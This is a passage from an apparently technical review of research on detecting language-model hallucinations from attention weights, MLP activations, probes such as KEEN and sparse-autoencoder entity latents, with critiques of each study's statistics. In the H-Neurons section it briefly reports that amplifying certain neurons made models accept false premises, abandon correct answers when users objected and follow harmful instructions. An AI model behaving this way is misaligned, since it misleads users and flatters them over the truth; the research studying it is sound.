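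The datasets can't rule out that the probe merely tracks fame. Each single-constraint dataset covers only one relation, so a probe that tracked only fame could still do well. Comparing players of equal popularity, or asking several questions about the same player, would be a stronger test, but the researchers report neither.

Using SAT Probe also requires knowing which tokens are the constraints. Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew this because they wrote the prompts from templates. They acknowledge that isolating the constraints in an arbitrary question may be difficult. In ordinary use, another program would have to find them, and its mistakes would add to the probe's.

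The researchers also trained a single probe, which they call a generalized predictor, for all seven one-constraint datasets. They trained it on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, so every relation in the test had also appeared in training. The experiment shows that one set of weights can work for several kinds of question seen in training, but not that the probe would work on a new relation, which other researchers have since tested directly.

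Even under these conditions, sharing a probe lowered the average AUROC across the seven datasets, and the drop was larger for larger models. The average fell from 0.82 to 0.80 for the 7B model, from 0.82 to 0.78 for the 13B model and from 0.80 to 0.74 for the 70B model. For football teams and the 70B model, the shared probe scored 0.71 and popularity scored 0.76, although the paper describes the shared probe as better than popularity.

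### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight is only a share of a head's attention, not the amount of information that the head moves. The attention contribution comes closer to that:

a(ℓ, h, c) = A(ℓ, h, c) · x(ℓ−1, c) · W_V · W_O

Here x(ℓ−1, c) is the hidden state of constraint token c after the previous layer, and W_V and W_O are two matrices of head h that together turn this hidden state into the vector the head can pass on. The attention weight scales that vector. For a constraint with several tokens, the researchers take the contribution with the largest norm.

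Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a token whose value vector has length 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 to another whose value vector has length 6. Their contributions have lengths 0.3 and 0.6, so the token with a sixth of the attention has twice the effect. Attention sinks make this mismatch a realistic concern. They are tokens that attract a lot of attention but carry little meaning, such as the marker that opens a text. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) cites evidence that sinks often have short value vectors, in which case they hardly affect the model's output even when they absorb most of a head's attention.

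Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that probes trained on attention weights did better than probes trained on the lengths of contributions, but their results support this only for questions with two constraints. With one constraint, the probes trained on contributions scored at least as well on every dataset for the 7B and 13B models. On citizenship, for instance, the 7B model's scores were 0.76 for contributions and 0.71 for weights.

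Neither measure identifies what the head has moved. The words a vector makes more probable depend on its direction, which its length does not capture. For Barack Obama, a head that copies "Chicago" could therefore score the same on either measure as one that copies "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues similarly found that the contribution from the subject in LLaMA-3-8B was as large for associated hallucinations as for correct answers.

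*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several right answers, decodes what attention takes from chosen tokens, such as the subject. Its technique, Token Lens, adds up this content and converts the sum into scores for possible next words. The study also applies Token Lens to earlier answers to test whether attention to them helps the model avoid repeating itself. If it does, strong attention to a word can make that word less likely to appear. SAT Probe cannot detect whether attention makes a word more or less likely, although its regression can give a head a negative weight if that head's attention tends to accompany errors.

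### Attention after the answer has appeared

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, tested the link between attention and constraints on 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport rules. Many depend on a rule the question doesn't state, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs. Marín ran each question twice, once with the right answer appended and once with a plausible wrong one. Each answer was a single token, and Marín measured attention from that token back to the words that determine the answer.

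In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, an average of 60–65% of the attention from the right answer went to those words, compared with 42–46% from the wrong answer. At the best layer, the rank-biserial correlation was between 0.35 and 0.43, which under the usual definition corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.68 to 0.72. A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed no significant difference, possibly because its tokenizer split some answers into pieces.

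The attention gap is in the same direction as SAT Probe's results, but it is weaker evidence that attention predicts errors, because the model didn't choose either answer and the two runs differ in the token from which Marín read the attention. A word that fits the question may attend more to related words whether or not the model could have recalled it. Marín proposes a control with an unrelated word of similar frequency, and presents the gap as a correlation, not a cause.

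Other recent detectors ignore constraints, so nobody has to mark them. SinkProbe, by Binkowski and colleagues, calculates the average attention each token receives from the tokens after it. It passes the few highest values from each head to a logistic regression. In tests on four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from about 0.84 to 0.88 on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and from 0.76 to 0.82 on NQ-Open (real search queries).

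SinkProbe did best in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead was often tiny. On NQ-Open it was at most 0.005 ahead of the runner-up, while scores varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between test folds. The main comparison includes only attention-based detectors, so it doesn't show whether SinkProbe would beat a detector based on the model's confidence.

SinkProbe and SAT Probe may partly measure the same thing, since attention that goes to a sink can't go to the subject. But SinkProbe uses the finished answer as well as the prompt. The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt, while weaker ones are increasingly likely to be in the answer, and performance improved markedly when the researchers included two to five sinks per head. Binkowski and colleagues found that the probe relied more on sinks with long value vectors, which do affect the output, but they describe the signal as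 correlational.

Another group of detectors uses attention from each new token to the previous one. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents RAUQ, which needs no labelled answers. In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the strongest average attention between consecutive tokens. For each token, it combines that attention with the token's probability and the model's confidence in the earlier tokens. It then averages the results over the reply and reports the highest uncertainty among the middle layers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) traces the method to the observation that, in several example texts, a few heads tended to pay less attention to the previous token when the model was heading towards a wrong answer.

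*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) supports part of this. Attention to the immediately preceding token had the strongest link with hallucination, but most heads showed almost no link. Among the heads that did show one, some attended more during hallucinations and others attended less. This signal is hard to connect to fact recall because the token before an answer usually isn't the subject. For example, the last token in "The player was born in" is "in", not "player".

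### When more attention accompanies errors

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that attention to instructions predicts failure. One might expect it to predict success, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that instructions to a model are also constraints. Qi, Peng and colleagues took tasks that a model had already solved and added instructions that its successful answer already met, such as a certain length or keyword. Performance still fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, kept 85% of its correct answers on questions that require combining several facts.

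The researchers found that a larger share of attention went to the added instructions in failed attempts than in successful ones. This result probably differs from SAT Probe's because a director's name helps a model find the film, whereas a required word count doesn't help it find anything. Attention to constraints like word count may leave less for the task itself.

In graph retrieval, a system looks up facts in a database and adds them to the prompt as triples, such as "Conspiracy, release year, 2001". The text the model attends to then contains the answer, so the model's errors aren't failures of recall from memory. Li, Han and colleagues propose that a model is at risk of hallucinating when its attention concentrates on the shortest path of triples between the question and the answer, because it may neglect other relevant facts (*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation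 via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, 2025).

They measure this with the path reliance degree, which is the share of an answer token's attention that goes to the shortest path minus the share that goes to everything else, averaged over all heads, layers and answer tokens. It ranges from −1 to 1. A second measure, semantic alignment, compares the hidden states of the answer with those of the supplied facts.

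In 5,000 answers by Llama-2 7B to one-step questions about films, hallucinated answers had higher path reliance. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.18 standard deviations. Dividing the answers at the median of each measure gives a more complicated result.

| | High path reliance | Low path reliance |
|---|---|---|
| High semantic alignment | 9.5% hallucinated | 5.0% hallucinated |
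| Low semantic alignment | 10.9% hallucinated | 22.2% hallucinated |

Concentrated attention was associated with more errors when alignment was high and fewer when alignment was low. The error rate was by far the highest when path reliance and alignment were both low, which is closer to what SAT Probe would predict.

The difference between "high" and "low" is also small. The median of 0.727 on this measure means that a typical answer gave about 86% of its attention to the path, and the averages for the four groups correspond to between 85% and 88%. In a one-step question, the shortest path is normally the fact that the question asks for, so it is debatable whether attending to it counts as a shortcut.

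Path reliance alone, used as a detector, had an AUROC of 0.55 on Llama-2 7B and 0.51 on Qwen2.5 7B. Adding semantic alignment raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.67. The full detector of Li and colleagues reached 0.83 and 0.85, but that last improvement came from surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas.

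## Prediction studies: how strongly the subject activates the model

Attention weights indicate how much the last position takes from the subject, but not how much the earlier layers added to the subject's representation. Weak MLP activity at the last subject token would be a more direct sign of failed enrichment, but "weak" can refer to several quantities that don't always rise and fall together.

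### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

In Llama-style models, an MLP layer computes its output in two steps:

z = f(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)

m = W_down · z

Here x is the rescaled hidden state that enters the MLP, f is a nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the three Ws are weight matrices. Each entry of z is the activation of one neuron, and m is the vector that the MLP adds to the hidden state. The length of a vector such as m, also called its L2 norm and usually written ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

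A researcher who wants to know how strongly a name activates the model could measure:

- the norm of the MLP output, ‖m‖, which is how much one MLP adds at that token
- the norm of the whole hidden state, which is the length of the running sum so far
- the activations of individual neurons, which are the entries of z
- the MLP's share of the update, which is how much of the layer's change to the hidden state comes from the MLP and how much from attention

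The norm of the MLP output at the last subject token is the closest measure to what the enrichment account predicts. The norm of the hidden state can change very little even when the MLP output changes a lot. Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and the MLP adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The new length is √104, or about 10.2. Halving the MLP vector would make the new length √101, or about 10.05, which is only about 1.5% shorter. If the MLP vector pointed in the opposite direction to the hidden state, halving it would increase the new length from 8 to 9.

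### Why an unfamiliar name might produce less activity

The usual explanation comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave trained networks inputs such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The more these differed from the training data, the shorter the vectors in the networks' later layers became. The constant parts of the network therefore had more influence on the output, which moved towards the best guess possible without the image.

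Kang and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to a mismatch between the input and the weights. A weight matrix stretches vectors strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and training tends to align the strong directions with familiar inputs. The researchers measured the alignment with an overlap ratio:

r(x) = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

Px is the part of x that lies in the strongest directions of the matrix, so the overlap r is 1 if x lies entirely within those directions and 0 if it lies entirely outside them. Suppose a matrix triples lengths along the strongest directions and halves them along all others. An input of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8 gives an output of length √(0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0.25), or about 2.7. With an overlap of 0.4, the length is about 1.9.

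However, digits deliberately altered to fool the classifier produced longer vectors than ordinary digits in every layer. In a network trained to estimate people's ages, speckled noise also made the vectors longer, possibly because the network responded to the speckles as it does to wrinkles. An odd input can therefore cause strong activity if it resembles something the network has learned to respond to. Invented names often consist of familiar parts, so they could cause strong activity too.

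Cheang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that entities that appear more often in a language model's training data produce hidden states with larger norms. But Kang and colleagues measured norms only in image networks. Their one experiment with text, on Amazon reviews, tested whether predictions moved towards the constant guess. They did find the same shrinkage in networks with layer normalisation, a rescaling step similar to those in language models, which makes it more plausible that the result extends to language models.

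### The gap in LLaMA-3-8B

Cheang and colleagues compared hidden-state norms directly. They sorted wrong answers into associated and unassociated hallucinations according to how much the output changed when they blocked attention to the subject. For each answer, they averaged the norm of the hidden state over all tokens in the subject's name. They then divided each group's average by the average for correct answers.

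In LLaMA-3-8B, the ratio for unassociated hallucinations was below 1 in nearly every layer and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15, while the ratio for associated hallucinations stayed close to 1 throughout. In Mistral 7B, unassociated hallucinations also had smaller norms than associated ones, mainly in the earlier layers. These results fit the recall account if associated hallucinations, such as the Obama error, start from a well-enriched subject.

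The measurement is only indirect evidence about MLP activity at the last subject token because it uses the whole hidden state and includes the name's earlier tokens. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces than common ones, which could change the average even if the last token were no different.

The wording of the prompts also complicates the result. Cheang and colleagues asked about fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, with prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The relation comes before the subject, so it can influence the hidden states at the subject. If one group of answers included more birth dates than another, the relation could explain some of the gap between them.

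The researchers expect the gap to come from how often each subject appeared in the training data, and they found that unassociated hallucinations are most common for people with few Wikipedia page views. They do not compare norms among equally well-known people, so the gap may reflect only how well known the subjects are.

Cheang and colleagues also applied the overlap ratio to language models. They measured how much of the input to W_down, the vector of neuron activations, lay in that matrix's strongest directions at the layer where the norm dropped most for unassociated hallucinations. The overlap was significantly lower for unassociated than for associated hallucinations in both LLaMA and Mistral.

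This is the same mismatch that Kang and colleagues described, but it occurs at the subject of a factual question. It suggests that the model has learned less about these subjects. But low overlap doesn't by itself show that the MLP output is short, because the ratio depends only on the direction of the activation vector, and a long vector with low overlap can still produce a long output. The researchers also chose the layer for its large gap, so we can infer little from the result about enrichment in the other layers.

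### What a 5% gap is worth

How well such a gap separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how much the norm varies from one answer to the next, which averages do not reveal. If norms follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where the spread is the standard deviation and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The table gives the result for a gap of 5% and four assumed spreads, as percentages of the average norm for correct answers. The last column includes associated hallucinations, which made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, and assumes that their norms are distributed exactly like those of correct answers.

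| Assumed spread | AUROC, unassociated hallucinations | AUROC, all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With a 5% spread, a threshold halfway between the two averages would flag 69% of unassociated hallucinations, but it would flag 31% of both associated hallucinations and correct answers, so it couldn't help tell those two apart.

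A probe that Cheang and colleagues trained on the full hidden state at the last subject token scored 0.91 on unassociated hallucinations. The norm alone would need a spread of about 2.6% to match this. A detector could also combine norms from several layers, but this would help only if each layer added information that the others lacked.

### Detectors that use MLP activity

Existing detectors based on MLP activity measure it elsewhere in the text. An early one, in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023), measures it at the end of the question. Two later detectors, in *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), use the tokens of the finished answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of the H-Neurons detector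 on two small Gemma models.

| Study | What the detector reads | Position | Available before the answer? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | MLP activations in the last layer | End of the question | Yes | AUROC up to 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Agreement between attention and hidden-state updates in every layer | Answer tokens | No | AUROC 0.73–0.84 |
| Gao and colleagues | Relative contributions of selected neurons | Answer tokens | No | 70–84% correct on TriviaQA |
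| Cavus and colleagues | Relative contributions of selected neurons | Answer and other tokens | No | AUROC 0.61–0.97 |

Neither these studies nor the one by Cheang and colleagues tests the norm of the MLP output at the last subject token as a standalone detector.

Snyder and colleagues obtained their score of 0.76 with Falcon-40B on questions about birthplaces. Attention scores from the same point did better, at 0.81. By the end of the question, the last layer can reflect both steps of recall and the model's choice of its next word, so the result doesn't isolate enrichment. The classifier also received the full pattern of activations, which contains much more information than their strength. An unfamiliar subject doesn't easily explain one of the researchers' examples, in which Falcon-7B continued "Tsar Peter I was born in" with "1984" and a degree from a Croatian university.

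### The MLP's share of each update

The obvious way to measure the MLP's share would be to compare its output with the output of attention. Zhang and colleagues reject this because the MLP receives what attention has just added, and may merely reinforce it. Their ICR score instead compares two distributions over the 20 tokens that a given token attends to most:

ICR = JSD(projection, attention)

The attention distribution is the average over all heads. For the other distribution, Zhang and colleagues project the layer's update onto the hidden state of each of these tokens and convert the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The researchers interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the MLP did. They average the score over the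 answer's tokens and pass one number per layer to a small neural network.

They tested the probe on Gemma-2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B with four datasets. It beat five other detectors in 10 of 12 comparisons. Both losses were on TriviaQA, a fairly direct test of recall because the researchers ran it without supporting documents. An ordinary probe on hidden states scored 0.82 against 0.77 for Qwen and 0.77 against 0.73 for Llama. When the researchers trained the Llama probe on one of the other datasets and tested it on TriviaQA, it scored only between 0.57 and 0.63.

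The score also probably does not measure the MLP's share. In one experiment on Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention distribution with a uniform one, which removed any comparison between the update and attention. The AUROC fell only from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80, so most of the signal comes from how evenly the update is spread over the tokens. Moreover, attention heads transform the information they copy, so an update that came entirely from attention could still point away from the hidden states of the attended tokens and receive a high score.

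### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao and colleagues looked for individual neurons that predict errors. They measured the contribution of neuron j as

c(j) = |z(j)| · ‖w(j)‖ / ‖m‖

where w(j) is the column of W_down that belongs to the neuron. Because the formula divides by ‖m‖, the contributions would stay the same if every neuron became half as active. The measure can register a change in which neurons dominate, but not a general weakening of the MLP.

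The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They used GPT-4o to mark the words that contained the answer, then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These usually made up less than 0.1% of a model's neurons.

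On TriviaQA, the resulting classifiers were correct 70–84% of the time across six models, compared with 56–68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Gao and colleagues also tested them on questions about invented entities, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", which should be easy for any detector of unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy was 72–97% in five models, but 43% in Llama-3.1 8B, below the 51% for random neurons. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 81%, so much of the accuracy there didn't depend on which neurons were chosen.

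Amplifying the H-Neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply with the user. If so, the classifier detects a model's tendency to answer when it lacks the information, rather than a failure to retrieve a particular fact.

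Cavus and colleagues found that two to nine of about 348,000 neurons were enough to predict errors in their two Gemma models. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 0.63 on NQ-Open. They describe the gains on TriviaQA and BioASQ as larger than those in the original study, but they compare two measures on different scales, AUROC above 0.5 and the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

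The particular neurons seem largely interchangeable. Of the 22 neurons the researchers examined in Gemma 3 4B, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets. The BioASQ classifier also lost most of its advantage on the other datasets, scoring 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.65 on NQ-Open, so its near-perfect result on BioASQ probably depends a lot on features of the biomedical questions.

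Switching these neurons off did not make Gemma 3 4B more accurate, as would be expected if they caused hallucinations. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after switching off random neurons in the same layers. One possible reason accuracy did not improve is that Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative as well as positive weights, so their selection could include neurons that support correct answers.

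## Probe and steering studies: does the model recognise the entity?

A familiar name may change the direction of a hidden state more than its length, and a probe trained on the full vector can use both. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) built such a probe, called KEEN, to estimate how much a model has stored about an entity.

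### KEEN: one score per entity

KEEN needs only the entity's name. The researchers put the name into a neutral prompt, such as "This document describes Napoleon", and take the hidden state at the last subject token from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way up the model. In LLaMA-2 7B, these are layers 23 to 25 of 32. They rescale every entry to lie between 0 and 1 and average the three vectors into one, z. The score is

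score = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights. This is almost the same formula as for an ordinary error probe, but the training target is different. An error probe learns from single answers marked right or wrong, whereas KEEN learns from the model's accuracy over several questions about the entity:

y = correct answers / questions asked

Pythia 12B, for example, answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the probe's target for him is 0.67. The researchers took 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a collection of questions about famous and obscure entities, and generated an average of 5.3 questions for each. They tested the probe on subjects that were not in its training data.

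The table shows how well several predictors correlated with accuracy per subject. The attention and MLP columns are for probes trained on the outputs of the last attention layer and the last MLP layer at the same token.

| Model | Wikipedia page views | MLP output | Attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
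| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A correlation between 0.58 and 0.68 means that KEEN accounts for about 34–46% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the measured accuracy, since five questions give only a rough measure of what a model has stored. The MLP column comes closest here to testing MLP strength at the subject, but that probe received the whole output vector, taken from the top layer, long after enrichment.

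A second version of KEEN predicts the factuality of longer text, as measured by FActScore. This metric splits a biography written by the model into separate claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. KEEN's predictions correlated with FActScore at 0.66 for Vicuna 13B and up to 0.77 for Pythia 12B. Predictions from the probes trained on short answers also correlated with FActScore, at about 0.6, without retraining.

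Popularity is a stronger baseline than raw page views suggest. When Gottesman and Geva used a thresholded logarithm of the views instead, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's.

KEEN assigns the same risk to every question about an entity. As Gottesman and Geva point out, it can estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but it can't predict that the model will fail when asked which military academy he attended. This limitation can be hard to see when a test pools questions about many entities. Suppose a model answers six questions about each entity, and every score from zero to six is equally common. A perfect version of KEEN, which outputs the exact share of right answers for each entity, would have an AUROC of 0.88 over all the questions, but only 0.5 over the questions about any one entity.

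The researchers also tested whether the KEEN score follows changes in a model's knowledge. They trained LLaMA-2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and the subject's KEEN score by 0.18. The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but the KEEN scores of those entities hardly changed.

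Gottesman and Geva selected 85 entities that showed this mismatch. The entities' average accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while their average KEEN score had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then copied the subject's hidden states from an intermediate layer to just below the top of the model, skipping the layers between. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The subject's representation still contained the facts, but the later layers were preventing the model from producing them. KEEN, which reads only the subject's representation, did not detect this kind of extraction failure.

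### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

KEEN combines thousands of numbers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, the researchers looked for single SAE latents that distinguish known entities from unknown ones. A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state x into a list of latent activations a, and then rebuilds x from them:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x ≈ a · W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, so each hidden state activates only a few. Row j of W_dec is the direction d(j) that latent j contributes to the hidden state.

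The researchers used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model to complete facts about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

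They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a latent for unknown entities is

s = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f is the share of entities in a group for which the latent is active. A latent that is active for 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known entities.

The researchers chose the latent with the highest minimum score across the four types, because a latent might work for players but fail for songs. A latent that scores 0.5 on every type therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.2 on the fourth. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best candidates came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off.

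The chosen latents respond to small changes in a name. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent is active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent is active for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers also checked the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows the share of titles that activated each latent.

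| Model | Unknown-entity latent active | Known-entity latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models. But a detector based on the unknown-entity latent would miss nearly half of these songs in the Gemma models and about a quarter in Llama. Some titles may be familiar to the models because new songs often reuse old titles or common phrases. The researchers also acknowledge that the list may overlap with the training data.

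### From unfamiliar names to wrong answers

Separating these two groups is easier than predicting errors, because the groups are extremes by design and the model can still get most questions about a known entity wrong. For example, the film questions cover six attributes, including the director, genre and running time, and a film counts as known if the model gets two of them right and four wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that a model may guess some attributes of an entity it has stored nothing about.

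In the earlier example of six questions per entity, once the entities with one right answer are discarded, an average group of six entities has 20 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A latent that is active for exactly the unknown entities separates known from unknown entities perfectly. Yet it flags only 6 of the 16 wrong answers, and its AUROC for errors is 0.69, because in the other 10 the model recognises the subject but still gets the fact wrong. Cheang and colleagues have since retested probes on the subject's hidden state with errors sorted by cause.

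*Do I Know This Entity?* also tests error prediction directly, using a different set of latents. The researchers studied chat models, removed the questions that a model declined to answer, and read the latents at the last token before the answer. Because this token comes after the whole question, its latents can reflect the relation as well as the subject. The researchers ranked latents by a t-statistic, which divides the difference in average activation between right and wrong answers by the uncertainty in that difference. As before, they chose the latent with the best worst-case result across types.

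In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, the best latent predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The same latent is active in ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The researchers describe it as an uncertainty latent, and they found similar ones in Gemma 2 9B.

The score of 0.73 covers films, cities and songs. The researchers left out players because the model declined almost all of those questions. The test set mixed known and unknown entities, so part of the latent's score may come from how familiar the entity is. Differences in difficulty between the entity types could also have raised the score.

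### Unfamiliar names and odd-looking names

An invented name is often an unlikely sequence of tokens, so a latent that seems to detect unknown entities might only be detecting improbable text. To test this, the researchers compared the latents' activations with the probability the model assigned to each token in a large collection of web text. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.067, and the researchers concluded that token probability could not explain the activations.

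That conclusion is too strong for some of the latents, because a rarely active latent can't have a high correlation of this kind. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means the tokens it marks are more predictable than others by almost 0.9 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Gemma 2 9B but less than 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. A better check would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally probable.

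Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 upwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. But the invented names included "Norlandia" and "Karvistan", which look made up. Even the length of the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly.

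The researchers argue that the probe detects more than whether a name looks strange, because one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. This is some evidence for their claim, but obscure real names can look strange too. For example, "Nauru" is less probable as text than "France".

Their test of the model's refusals separates the two explanations better. It used a new set of questions, divided by how the names look.

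| Question type | Example | Questions | Result without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented name | The capital of Karvistan | 30 | 40% refused |
| Invented fact in a plausible setting | Who signed the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% refused |
| Obscure real entity | The capital of Nauru | 20 | 100% correct |
| Real name that sounds invented | The capital of Vanuatu | 10 | 60% correct, none refused |

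Gemma refused none of the real names that sound invented, so an odd-sounding name alone did not make it refuse. But it refused obviously invented names much more often than invented facts with plausible settings, so how a name sounds may still affect refusals. The numbers are small, and the group with plausible settings is imperfect because "Valmora" arguably sounds invented too.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used a stricter control. Its dataset contains 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and 240 invented names that follow the rules of Polish word formation and have about as many tokens as the real ones. Token count distinguished the two groups no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes on the hidden state at the end of the question still separated real names from invented ones in all four model families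 tested.

Brzezinka also compared two models before and after further training on Polish text. The rank correlation between the probe's score and a real entity's page views rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.10 to 0.28 in Mistral NeMo 12B. The names and the way the models split them into tokens had not changed, so the names' appearance can't explain the increase. Exposure to Polish text is a more likely reason. This is good evidence that the probes measure how familiar the model is with an entity, although that may be little more than a measure of the entity's popularity.

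A model's familiarity with an entity does not ensure accurate answers about it. For Qwen3 14B, the probe distinguished real Polish entities from invented ones, but only 16% of the model's answers were correct even for the best-known tenth of the real entities.

### Steering a model into refusing

Chat models learn to decline some questions by replying that they lack the information, which researchers call knowledge refusal. *Do I Know This Entity?* tests whether the entity latents influence this behaviour by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

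x_new = x + α · d

The researchers set the steering strength, α, to about twice the norm of the hidden state. They steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

Without steering, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the direction of the unknown-entity latent made it refuse almost all of them. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. For instance, it made the model invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents.

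They then altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that refusing depends on this direction. They had fitted the autoencoders to the base model, before chat training, so they suggest that chat training reuses a recognition mechanism the model already has.

Results were weaker in the two larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which already declined most questions about unknown entities, the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals. Stronger steering does not always produce more refusals. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and declined when α was between 200 and 400. At 500, it called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset are basketball players. At 800, it changed his surname to "Barnhart".

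Steering affects extraction too. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads that copy attributes from the subject to the last position attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the subject weakened the heads' attention to the subject, even for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it. Here, α was between a third and a half of the hidden state's length.

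The researchers compared these changes with the effects of ten random latents, averaged over the heads in later layers. The known-entity latent increased attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons for both Gemma models and in seven of the ten for Llama. The unknown-entity latent decreased attention significantly more than the random latent in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B.

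This may explain why SAT Probe works. If recognising a name makes the model attend to it more, then attention weights at the last position are partly an indirect measure of how familiar the subject is. That would also explain why SAT Probe worked almost as well with only the lower half of the network.

### A default refusal, and the names that switch it off

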